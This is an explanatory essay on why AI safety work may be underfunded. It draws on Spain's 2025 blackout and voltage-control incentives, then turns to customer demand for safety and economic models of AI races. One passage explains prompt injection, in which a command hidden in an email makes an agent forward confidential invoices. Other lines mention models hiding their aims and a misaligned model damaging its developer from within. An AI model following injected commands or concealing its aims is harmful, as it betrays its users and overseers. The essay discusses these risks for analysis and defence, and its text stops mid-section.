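On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in less than 90 seconds, leaving around 50 million people without electricity in Europe's worst blackout in more than 20 years. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated, and ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the final report the following March. The panel found that high voltage caused the blackout, the first time it had brought down a European grid on this scale. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, citing the report, notes that more inertia would not have prevented the blackout.

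The trouble began about half an hour earlier, when power and voltage started to swing. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that both steps left the lines more lightly loaded. A lightly loaded line can produce more reactive power than it consumes, which raises the voltage. Power plants can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power.

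Shortly after 12:32, large wind and solar plants in Spain cut their output by about 500 MW. They were absorbing reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so this also reduced their absorption when the grid needed more. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that at 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost another 727 MW near Badajoz, and within two seconds of that, 928 MW elsewhere. Each loss further reduced absorption and raised the voltage at the remaining plants. By 12:33:24 the peninsula had lost its last connection to the rest of Europe.

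Some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, because their owners had set the protective equipment to trip below the required limits. Others had almost no margin. Spain allowed its main lines to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, while some plants had to stay connected only up to 435.

#### What plants had to do

Coal, gas, nuclear and hydro plants had been required to help control voltage since 2000, and renewable plants since 2014, according to the Spanish regulator, CNMC (2025). When the voltage on the main lines went above 410 kilovolts, conventional plants under the operator's voltage rules had to absorb reactive power up to their required limits. But a plant complied if it met the standard in 75 percent of the samples taken in an hour. It could therefore fall short for 15 minutes of every hour, much longer than the minute and a half that the whole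 collapse took.

Several large conventional plants did not meet even that standard. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, lists "no economic consequence" for missing it. The procedure had provided for fines since 2000, but Morão found that the body responsible for designing them never did.

Only 10 or 11 conventional plants were available for this work that day, the fewest since the start of the year. The operator, Red Eléctrica, had lost one the evening before and decided not to replace it. Morão links that decision to the operator's incentives. The regulator rewarded it based on the volume of energy it contracted for voltage control, not on reliability, and politicians and the public were complaining about the cost. The pressure continued. In November 2026 the regulator cut Red Eléctrica's performance payment for 2025 by 84 percent, partly because its use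 of gas plants to stabilize the grid had risen sharply, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026).

Wind and solar plants, by contrast, had to keep their reactive power within a fixed ratio to their output, measured by the hour, and faced penalties if they did not. Many could have controlled voltage instead. Morão puts their capacity at 24,000 MW, but Red Eléctrica sent instructions by email and plants had a few days to carry them out. In Portugal, the operator sends instructions to renewable plants above 1 MW in real time. None of Portugal's generators disconnected during the 78 seconds in which Spain's were failing one after another, although the collapse then spread to Portugal. This is encouraging for the Portuguese arrangement, but it isn't a clean test because the disturbance started in Spain.

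#### Payment or enforcement

It is unclear whether Spain's conventional plants were paid for voltage control. The CNMC describes the old arrangements for such services as unpaid duties, while Morão writes that the operator had scheduled the plants for voltage control and compensated them. These accounts can both be true if the €1.2 billion constraint mechanism covered the cost of running when the operator asked, but not the reactive power itself. In that case, a plant could be paid for running even if it controlled the voltage badly.

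The clearest failure at these plants was in enforcement. They had the equipment, a legal duty and probably some money, but nothing happened to them if they fell short. A new payment with equally weak checks might have changed very little, so a fund alone may not improve safety work at AI companies either. But enforcing the existing rule better would not have been enough, because the rule did not say how fast a plant had to respond. One plant moved in the right direction but too slowly. Another absorbed too little because the operator had not sent the instruction that it sent on similar days.

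Payment mattered more for wind and solar. Enforcement was poor here too, as nearly 22 percent of the 850 plants that generated the most that day failed to meet their required ratio. But even with perfect compliance, the plants would have absorbed less whenever their output fell. Nobody paid for or required a quick response, so owners had no reason to invest in anything better. Either payment or a requirement combined with a faster way of sending instructions could have solved this problem.

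The largest unused resource in southern Spain was reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, which staff had to switch by hand. Morão reports that at 12:33, reactors worth 2,700 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) were disconnected, some of them because operators had removed them minutes earlier when the swings pushed voltage down. Conventional plants in the south were absorbing 2,315 Mvar and could have absorbed 1,002 more, while the 332 renewable plants were absorbing 185. According to pv magazine, operators also had no live view of the gap between the reactive power they needed and what generators were supplying. Paying generators would not have automated the reactors or given operators that view.

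So payment, enforcement, rule design and grid operation all failed, and the panel declined to name a single cause. Its simulations suggest that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but improving any of the four could have provided that margin.

#### What Spain changed

Red Eléctrica proposed a new voltage service in 2021. The CNMC ran two trials and approved a version on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout. All plants kept their basic, unpaid duty. Plants able to follow the operator's instructions in real time could volunteer for a paid service, with penalties for failing to deliver. The CNMC also created local markets for capacity beyond the basic duty.

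Volunteers were slow to qualify. By January 2026, 334 plants had applied, but only 77 had taken the tests and 35 had passed. Testing and price were both obstacles. Plants earned €1 for each megavar-hour, but a solar plant that controls voltage at night has to buy electricity to run its equipment, so some owners stopped providing the service when their plants were not generating.

CNMC's *Resolución de 30 de junio de 2026* (2026) therefore raised the payment to €2 when a plant is generating and to €5, plus an allowance for the electricity it uses, when it is not. Plants that fail to deliver pay a penalty of 1.2 times the relevant price. Participating plants also receive €2.70 a day per megawatt of capacity if they deliver at least half of the required reactive power in hours when they are drawing electricity from the grid. The scheme thus pays plants for being available as well as for what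 they deliver. Plants that stay on the basic service still earn nothing for it and pay €1 per megavar-hour when they fall short.

By 22 June 2026, plants with 22,000 MW of capacity, out of a possible 63,000 MW, could follow instructions in real time. The CNMC estimates that payments would total about €214 million a year if 70,000 MW eventually joined, which consumers might have to pay. It hopes that some of this will be recovered because fewer gas plants will have to run just to control voltage. It is too early to tell how much the higher price has added, because that figure dates from before the change.

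The expert panel recommended changes that do not depend on paying generators, including automatic switching for reactors and a lower voltage limit in Spain. After several attempts to restore power from within Spain failed, the panel also called for realistic tests of restart plants every three years. The Spanish regulator has since warned that the country has never fully tested its restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

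Enforcement has moved more slowly than payment. The CNMC opened its cases in April 2026 and expects to close about fifty of them in March 2027, leaving Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). In early December 2026 it was preparing its first proposed fines, for minor infractions and capped at €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Only three cases involved allegations in the most serious category, and El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) names Red Eléctrica's parent company and the power company Iberdrola among the companies accused.

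## Which safety work do AI customers already pay for?

An AI developer can often sell safety to one customer at a time, which no one can do with a steady grid frequency. A bank that gives its customers a chatbot does not want it to invent loan terms or reveal account details, and the bank can choose the developer that best prevents this. To the extent that safety work is like this, customers already pay for it and it needs no other funding.

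Even if a developer doesn't charge separately for safety work, the work may help it win new clients, charge more or keep existing clients. It may also help the developer avoid a lawsuit, a fine or a repair bill.

### Who benefits

| Safety work | Who benefits most | Can a customer see the benefit? | How it pays the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for bad advice | Client companies and their users | Yes, by trying the model | New sales, renewed contracts |
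| Testing for help with weapons | The general public | Hardly | Avoided losses |
| Blocking hijacked instructions | Client companies | Partly, by staging attacks | New sales, sometimes a separate fee |
| Detecting stolen accounts | The account holder | Yes, after an alert | Renewed contracts |
| Detecting criminal customers | Their victims | No | Avoided losses, less the lost customer |
| Keeping a response team on standby | Clients and the public | Only after an incident | Renewed contracts, avoided losses |
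| Research on following instructions | Client companies | Yes, in everyday use | New sales |
| Research on detecting concealed aims | The developer and the public | No | Avoided losses |

Work to reduce bad advice is the clearest example of safety work that customers pay for. If a travel agency's chatbot wrongly tells people that the law entitles them to a refund, the agency has to pay the refunds or deal with angry customers. Before choosing a model, the agency can test several on its past enquiries and count the mistakes, so a developer that finds and fixes such errors has a better product to sell.

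Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon mostly protects people who aren't customers. Customers have some interest in the result, because none of them wants its own chatbot to give out instructions for making one. But a travel agency loses nothing if the same model gives those instructions to someone with a different account. The agency also can't practically repeat the test, because that takes specialist knowledge.

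The safeguards that follow from such tests can even make a model less useful to honest customers. In a July 2026 summary of its safety practices, Anthropic says it restricts high-risk work such as searching software for vulnerabilities, which defenders need to do as well as attackers. Security professionals have to apply for access.

Companies that let AI agents act for them have good reason to pay for protection against prompt injection, because they are usually the victims. In this kind of attack, someone hides a command in an email or web page, and the agent follows it as if it came from its user, perhaps by forwarding confidential invoices. Companies can also hire people to attack their agents and see whether the attacks work.

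Detecting account abuse only sometimes benefits the customer. If a thief steals a customer's login, the customer will be glad that someone noticed. But sometimes the account holder is the criminal. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Anthropic's investigators caught Chinese hackers using its model, Claude, to break into infrastructure networks in Vietnam, and North Korean fraudsters using it to get IT jobs at American companies. Closing such an account loses the developer a paying customer, and the people it protects may never find out.

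A contract can guarantee that a response team will answer a client within an hour, but the client cannot judge how good the team is until something goes wrong. Some of the team's work also helps people who have no contract. For example, warning other developers about a new kind of attack protects their customers.

Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably helps sell the model. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask. Research on whether a model is hiding its aims is much harder to sell, because customers would see no difference in daily use. Competitors can also use the findings if the developer publishes them.

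The developer is also a customer for its own models, so it may still want that research for its own protection. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes the warnings Anthropic gave investors in its prospectus, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the company from within.

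### A model of safety that sells

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out mathematically how much safety ordinary profit-seeking would produce. Tsoy assumes that one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. The language model lowers their costs but occasionally causes an accident, such as bad legal advice, that loses a firm money or damages its reputation. The provider pays nothing for accidents, so its only reason to invest in safety is that firms will pay more for access to a safer model.

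Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

At each step, everyone anticipates what will follow. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

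*a* + *b* ÷ *N*^β

where *N* is the total amount of useful safety training, *b* is the accident cost that training can reduce, and β measures how quickly it does so. Everything else is in *a*, including ordinary production costs and accidents that no amount of training would prevent. Suppose *a* is $20, *b* is $2 and β is ½. A unit then costs $22 when *N* is 1, $21 when *N* is 4 and $20.20 when *N* is 100, so the early training does most of the good.

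The total *N* equals *k* + *n*^ρ, where *k* is the firm's own training and *n* is the provider's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because general training is less useful for a firm's work than training on its own data.

#### What the client firms do

A firm adds training until the last unit saves only as much as it costs, which happens when

*N* = (β*bA* ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

Here λ is the price of a unit of the firm's training, and *A* measures how much its profit falls when its unit cost rises. If the provider's work already reaches this level, the firm adds nothing. Otherwise the firm makes up the difference. More work by the provider therefore reduces the firms' work, but never the total.

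Tsoy proves that firms generally do more safety training than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because each firm ignores the losses its training causes its rivals. Suppose five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0, for unrelated products, to nearly 1, for near-identical ones), and one does some extra training that saves it a dollar on its current sales. According to Tsoy's formulas, its profit rises by $1.17, because lower costs also let it win business from the others. The other four lose 67 cents between them, so the industry gains only 50 cents.

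Consumers gain another 75 cents from lower prices, which brings the total benefit to $1.25. The firm therefore does slightly less safety work than would be best for everyone in the market. If the products were more alike, at 0.8 on the scale, the firm would gain $1.41 and the total benefit would be only $1.19, so it would do too much safety work even by that standard. A crowded market can still end up less safe, because firms with thin profits have less reason to invest in anything.

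#### What the provider does

The provider has already paid for its training when it negotiates the fees. Each firm then pays it only part of what the training is worth, depending on their bargaining power. Similarly, the plant owner paid the whole cost of holding reserve and received a twentieth of the benefit.

Suppose again that there are five firms, that each wants *N* to be 10, and that training costs the same per unit whoever does it. Let ρ be ½, and count the language model's starting level as one unit. The cheapest plan is for the provider to raise *n* to 6.25. But if it charges flat subscriptions and captures half the value it creates, it stops at about 1.56. The firms make up the difference, so their products are just as safe. But together, they and the provider buy about 44.3 units of training, when 42.75 would have been enough. The firms would gladly pool their money to pay the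 provider to do more, but they can't because each negotiates separately.

With enough clients, the provider does so much safety work that the clients add none of their own, and its decision alone determines how safe the products are. In the earlier example, it would collect half of the $1.17, or 58 cents, which is a little more than the industry's gain of 50 cents but far less than the full $1.25. If it captured only 40 percent, it would collect 47 cents and do less safety work than even the industry would want. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may underinvest. Charging by the token makes the problem worse, because the fee raises each firm's running costs and leaves less value to share.

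#### What rules and money do

A minimum standard for the firms' finished products has no effect if they already meet it. In the example, a minimum of 8 changes nothing, while a minimum of 12 makes each firm add two units. If a minimum for the provider forces *n* up to 6.25, the firms cut back and *N* stays at 10, so the rule saves money without making anything safer. The provider's minimum raises the total only if it exceeds what the firms would have reached anyway.

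Neither kind of rule ever reduces the total in Tsoy's analysis, but a very strict rule could drive the provider out of the market or lead firms not to use the language model. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, and Spain's experience with voltage control shows that this is a strong assumption.

Tsoy also considers subsidies. If firms still do some of their own training, only a subsidy to the firms makes their products safer. If the provider does all the training, a subsidy to the provider can make those products safer. It can also solve the firms' problem of organising a joint payment, and the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies involved. Shared funding may therefore be useful even in a market where customers pay for safety.

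If firms already pay for accidents, making the provider share that liability changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. New liability usually encourages more training, but it also lowers everyone's profits, which discourages training. According to a brief extension of the analysis, competition between providers would lower fees without changing safety, as long as switching providers is difficult.

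The analysis covers everyday errors that become rarer at a predictable rate as training increases, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. The provider's incentive comes only from accidents that cost its clients something. Harm to anyone else affects its decisions only if a court, a regulator or bad publicity turns it into a cost for a client or, in the version with liability, for the provider. Tsoy also assumes that safety training never makes the language model less useful, which is reasonable for training that prevents bad legal advice but less so for restrictions that get in a security researcher's way.

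### What business buyers ask for

Companies say they want safe products. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) surveyed 3,003 American business decision makers in July 2026, including 500 at companies with at least 5,000 employees. In that group, 78 percent called accuracy very important when deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms, 75 percent said the same of security, privacy and data handling, and 73 percent of legal and compliance requirements. Only 52 percent called total cost very important, placing it eighth out of 12 factors.

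They gave similar reasons for past decisions. Among the largest companies that had changed their AI arrangements in the previous year, 48 percent gave security, privacy or data governance as a major reason, and 22 percent gave lower cost. Survey answers like these may overstate how much companies care about security. In Foundry's *AI Priorities Study* (2026), another survey of business buyers, respondents reported "mixed attention" to security and governance, even though AI agents had made both more important.

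Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells safety filters at a published price. The filters block harmful content and "prompt attacks", which include attempts to hijack a model's instructions (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025). AWS cut the price of its content filters by 80 percent, to $0.15 per 1,000 units of text (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024), which implies an earlier price of $0.75.

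Clients can also use the filters with models from other companies, including OpenAI and Google, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*. This is close to a separate market for a support service, and no regulator had to create it. But each client buys protection only for its own application, so its filter does not stop a criminal who uses the same model through another account.

In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, a start-up whose software attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, because it expected clients to want such testing. OpenAI claimed that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used Promptfoo's tools, and called evaluation, security and compliance "foundational requirements" for businesses that use AI agents. An industry analyst quoted in Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) agreed that large companies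 already treated agent security as a requirement. The acquisition is better evidence of demand than OpenAI's claims, since OpenAI was promoting a product it was about to sell. Some of Promptfoo's software is also free, so the number of users does not show how much they paid.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn that the company had found "synergies" between safety research and what businesses want, because "businesses value trust and reliability". A manager at the software company Salesforce said that its clients, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Both companies had an interest in saying so, since Anthropic sells Claude and Salesforce was its partner. Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks supported the clients' view.

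Yet Kahn attributes most of Claude's success with businesses to its performance, above all at writing software. The design company Figma chose it because it wrote good code. Microsoft adopted it for some office tasks because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better than OpenAI's models. These customers may also have valued safety, but they would probably have bought a slightly less safe model that wrote better code.

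Anthropic's results in 2026 also suggest that performance matters more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the company's slower third-quarter growth mainly to the quality of its models compared with its rivals', and partly to the data-retention terms of its Fable model. Whatever the purpose of those terms, customers who object to a developer keeping their data make monitoring harder, because nobody can review conversations that the developer has deleted.

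Budgets also limit what safety work customers will pay for. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, June 2026) described "sticker shock" among corporate customers and cited a Bain survey in which 40 percent of companies reported AI cost savings below 10 percent. A month later, 64 percent of decision makers at the largest companies Morning Consult surveyed still expected to spend more with their current AI providers. Customers under pressure to justify their AI spending will find it easier to defend a filter that protects their own data than a contribution to general safety research.

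Caution can also drive customers away. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company would not agree to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or not buy at all.

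### What customers leave unpaid

Commercial demand for safety work therefore exists, and it may well be enough to fund work on accuracy, data security and hijacked agents. But "security" in these surveys and sales pitches mostly means the client's own security. Nobody asked the decision makers how much extra they would pay to stop a model from helping a stranger attack a third party. Customers have least reason to pay for work such as testing whether models help with weapons, catching criminals among a developer's own customers, sharing warnings with rivals, and much of the research on models' concealed aims.

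Developers still have a financial reason to do some of this. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says a serious failure could lead to legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security spending, slower launches and the loss of business clients' trust. After a scandal, even a hospital or bank that wasn't harmed might well leave the developer.

That incentive works only if people can trace the harm to the developer and make the developer pay. When an attacker has used several models, or nobody discovers that a model was involved, the developer may lose nothing. The largest losses could also be more than any company can cover. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

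Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus has little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The omission is unsurprising in a document meant for investors, but customers have the least reason to pay to reduce those risks.

A developer's owners can choose to pay for this work anyway. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. This status lets its directors legally spend money on people who will never be customers, but does not set an amount. Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing, the company played down how much it is willing to sacrifice for safety.

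## Why might competing developers underfund safety work?

A company has reason to do safety work that customers don't pay for if it would otherwise bear the damage itself. Four things weaken that reason for AI developers. Much of the damage would fall on outsiders, and a disaster could cost more than the company owns. Competitors can benefit from safety research without paying for it. The first company to build a far more capable system may also win an enormous reward.

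Harm to outsiders and free riding also explain why power plants provide too little frequency control. The limit on what a company can pay matters less on a grid, and grids have no real equivalent of the reward for arriving first.

### An example in billions of dollars

Suppose AI disasters would cost an expected $100 billion if nobody did any safety work. (The expected loss is the cost of a disaster multiplied by its probability.) If all developers together spend *S* billion dollars on safety, the expected loss in billions falls to

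100 ÷ (1 + *S*)

The first $1 billion of safety spending halves the expected loss, to $50 billion. The ninth billion reduces the loss by $1.1 billion, but the tenth would reduce it by only $0.9 billion, which is less than it costs. The best total for society is therefore *S* = 9, which leaves an expected loss of $10 billion.

Now suppose there is one developer, and it would bear 20 percent of any loss through lost sales, damage to its own business and compensation. It stops spending when its last dollar saves it one dollar. In general, a firm that would bear *b* billion of the original $100 billion stops at

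*S* = √*b* − 1

With *b* = 20, it spends about $3.5 billion and leaves an expected loss of $22 billion.

If four developers would each bear 5 percent of the loss, and anyone's safety work protects them all, each wants total spending on safety to reach only √5 − 1 billion dollars, or about $1.2 billion. They might contribute $0.3 billion each. At that total, the expected loss is about $45 billion.

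The four firms together still bear 20 percent of the loss, so they would gain by agreeing to spend $3.5 billion. The gap between $9 billion and $3.5 billion is therefore due to the externality, and the gap between $3.5 billion and $1.2 billion to free riding. Making the firms pay for the harm they cause would narrow the first gap, and pooling their money would close the second.

These numbers are invented, and the example exaggerates free riding by assuming that all safety work protects everyone equally. A filter on one company's model mostly prevents harm from that model. New knowledge about how to train honest models comes closer to protecting everyone equally.

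### Harm to outsiders

Customers' demand for safe products does little to protect people who aren't customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car whose failure injures pedestrians. The manufacturer pays for only part of the harm, so it spends too little on prevention.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review by an international group of experts, lists market failures among the obstacles to managing AI risk. Harm from AI can be diffuse, delayed and hard to trace, and it can fall on third parties. The report also describes how competition can create a trade-off between speed and safety.

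This argument explains why developers might underspend, but it doesn't show that they do, or by how much. The previous year's edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), based a similar argument on economic theory and acknowledged that empirical evidence was scarce. It compared AI harms to pollution and said companies may spend too little on prevention when the consequences are years away.

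That edition also gave the main reply: a developer that releases a dangerous model can lose its users' trust, which over several years may matter more than getting a product out quickly. In the example, if reputation doubled each of the four firms' shares of the loss to 10 percent, total spending would rise from $1.2 billion to $2.2 billion, a substantial improvement but still far short of $9 billion.

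A developer that bears only a twentieth of the loss from an accident stops spending on safety while more spending would still benefit society as a whole, because most of that benefit goes to others. A power plant owner sells its energy instead of holding capacity in reserve for the same reason.

### Free riding on safety knowledge

Discovering a safety technique costs the same whether one developer uses it or ten do. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that these upfront costs, together with the benefits that spill over to competitors, lead AI companies to do too little safety research. Trout works for an insurer that covers AI risks, and so has an interest in the article's proposed remedy, a form of compulsory insurance.

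Developers also share a reputation. Trout compares a major AI accident to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged the whole nuclear industry. Every developer would benefit if the least careful one improved, but each would prefer someone else to pay for it.

Unlike grid frequency, knowledge can be kept secret. A developer can withhold a useful safety method from its rivals and advertise its own model as safer, which gives it more reason to invest. But then its rivals' models stay dangerous, or the rivals spend their own money discovering the same method. If four companies each spend $1 billion to find one technique, they waste $3 billion.

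Industry bodies offer a way to avoid this. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research. In March 2025 its members announced an agreement to share information, but they have published few details of how it works. Companies can also cooperate directly. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot.

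Sharing spreads knowledge that companies already have, but doesn't oblige anyone to produce more. A joint fund could, if its members agreed to contribute enough and could not easily leave.

Competition law may discourage deeper cooperation. Felstead lists four concerns: that competitors will restrict output, fix prices, divide up markets or exchange commercially sensitive information. An agreement to share test methods has fairly little to do with these, but an agreement among all the leading developers to pause work on stronger models looks much more like restricting output. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter companies. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators which kinds of safety cooperation they would permit.

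### Damages that no company could pay

Courts can make developers pay for the harm they cause to outsiders. Suppose each of the four firms is responsible for a quarter of the expected loss and must compensate every victim. The industry then bears the full $100 billion, which removes the externality. But each firm still considers only its own $25 billion when deciding how much to spend on safety, so total spending reaches √25 − 1, or $4 billion. This is more than three times what the firms would spend without liability, but they still free ride on shared research.

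Liability also works only up to the value of the company. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it could not pay what a court might order. A 10 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster and a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion disaster both have an expected loss of $100 billion. A single developer worth $200 billion and liable for all the damage could pay for at most a fifth of the $1 trillion disaster, so it would spend about $3.5 billion on prevention. It could pay for only a fiftieth of the $10 trillion disaster, so it would spend about $0.4 billion to prevent that one.

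A developer has reason to prevent any disaster that would bankrupt it, but it loses nothing more from damage beyond that point. If two such disasters have the same expected loss to society, the developer therefore has less incentive to prevent the rarer, larger one.

Trout adds that companies may expect the government to rescue them, and that founders in a young industry tend to be overconfident. Trout sees ordinary product accidents as less of a problem, because companies that cause them risk losing customers as well as being sued. Underfunding is worst for catastrophes that harm people outside the market.

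A blackout can also cost more than any one power company could pay. But a grid would have reason to buy reserve even if every company on it could pay its debts in full, because the owner in the earlier example would still have sold its energy.

### The reward for arriving first

A power plant that sells energy instead of holding reserve earns an extra $20 per megawatt-hour, but this gives it no advantage over its rivals in the next hour. An AI developer that moves staff and computing power from safety to capability research may gain a lead that lasts. If each dollar a firm spends on safety in the example also costs it another dollar in expected profit because it falls behind, the four firms' total safety spending drops from $1.2 billion to about $0.6 billion, and the expected loss rises to $63 billion. The firms as a group do not bear this extra cost, because the profit one firm loses by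 falling behind goes to another.

#### The first racing model

Much of the later work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which was published as a journal article in 2016. The paper models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

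A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* stands for enmity. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster, so at *e* = 1, losing the race is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose

*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose one fifth, and the risk is 80 percent. If the two teams care half as much about who wins, they choose complete safety.

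More information makes this race more dangerous. If the two teams learn how capable they are, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak, reckless one will win.

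#### When subsidies backfire

If safety is too expensive for companies in a race, a government might try to make it cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study subsidies for computing power, which a developer can use for either safety or performance. In their model, each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Its chance of avoiding a disaster rises with the computing power it devotes to safety and falls as its system becomes more capable, with a number θ affecting how much it falls.

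Suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. A developer that doubles its spending of computing power on each multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^((1 − θ)/2), where θ measures how steeply danger rises with performance. If θ is ½, the odds improve by 19 percent. If θ is 2, they fall by 29 percent, because the added danger outweighs the added safety. Cheaper computing for everyone therefore makes the race safer only when θ is below 1.

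Subsidising just one developer can also make the race more dangerous. A moderate subsidy often does, while a huge one makes the race safe because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can concentrate on safety. That result depends on the winner's prize being fixed, because a company that also earned more from a better system would still have a reason to hurry.

Subsidizing the more careful company is not reliably better either. The subsidy helps if that company is much more careful than its rivals and only the winner can cause a disaster. If it is only slightly more careful, its rivals may respond by cutting corners, and the extra danger can outweigh the safety the careful company adds. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computer over many combinations of numbers but did not prove them in general. The results are still a good reason to distinguish paying for safety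 work from giving developers resources and hoping they use them for safety.

#### More firms, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competitors affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In the paper, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

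When the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, they race to reach AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. In an interview with UChicago News, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources always speed up the race. Below the threshold, they also reduce the risk because each firm spends part of the money on safety, but above it they increase the risk.

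Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm can credibly commit to moving carefully, its rivals should slow down too. This may be why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology, since a rule that binds every firm relieves the competitive pressure on each of them.

#### When self-interest is enough

Companies can sometimes restrain themselves without a regulator. In September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this debate in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and ask when two profit-seeking firms would choose to slow down.

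Their firms can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research, advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The results depend on how dangerous racing is:

- When the danger is low, the firms race.
- When it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
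- When it is high, the firms can sustain pacing, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

In one of their moderate cases, two evenly matched firms would each earn 0.400, measured against current profit, if both slowed down and 0.345 if both raced. But a firm with a small lead would earn only 0.340 if it slowed down while its rival kept racing, so it races too.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If firms can hide new capabilities until they release a product, a firm that stops cooperating can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger increased when teams knew more about capabilities, but teams in their model choose only once and can't react to each other's choices. Openness is more likely to help when firms watch each other for years.

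In this model, the firms weigh only the danger to their own profits. A disaster that killed many outsiders but left both firms in business would not slow them at all. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms' leaders cared about outsiders.

#### How much of the problem is the race?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the reward for arriving first from the harm that each developer imposes on the others. Gan models three companies passing through a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company puts a fixed 5 percent of its computing power into safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

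In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies take 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. They would take 69 months under a common rule that maximizes their joint profit. Gan then removes the two causes one at a time.

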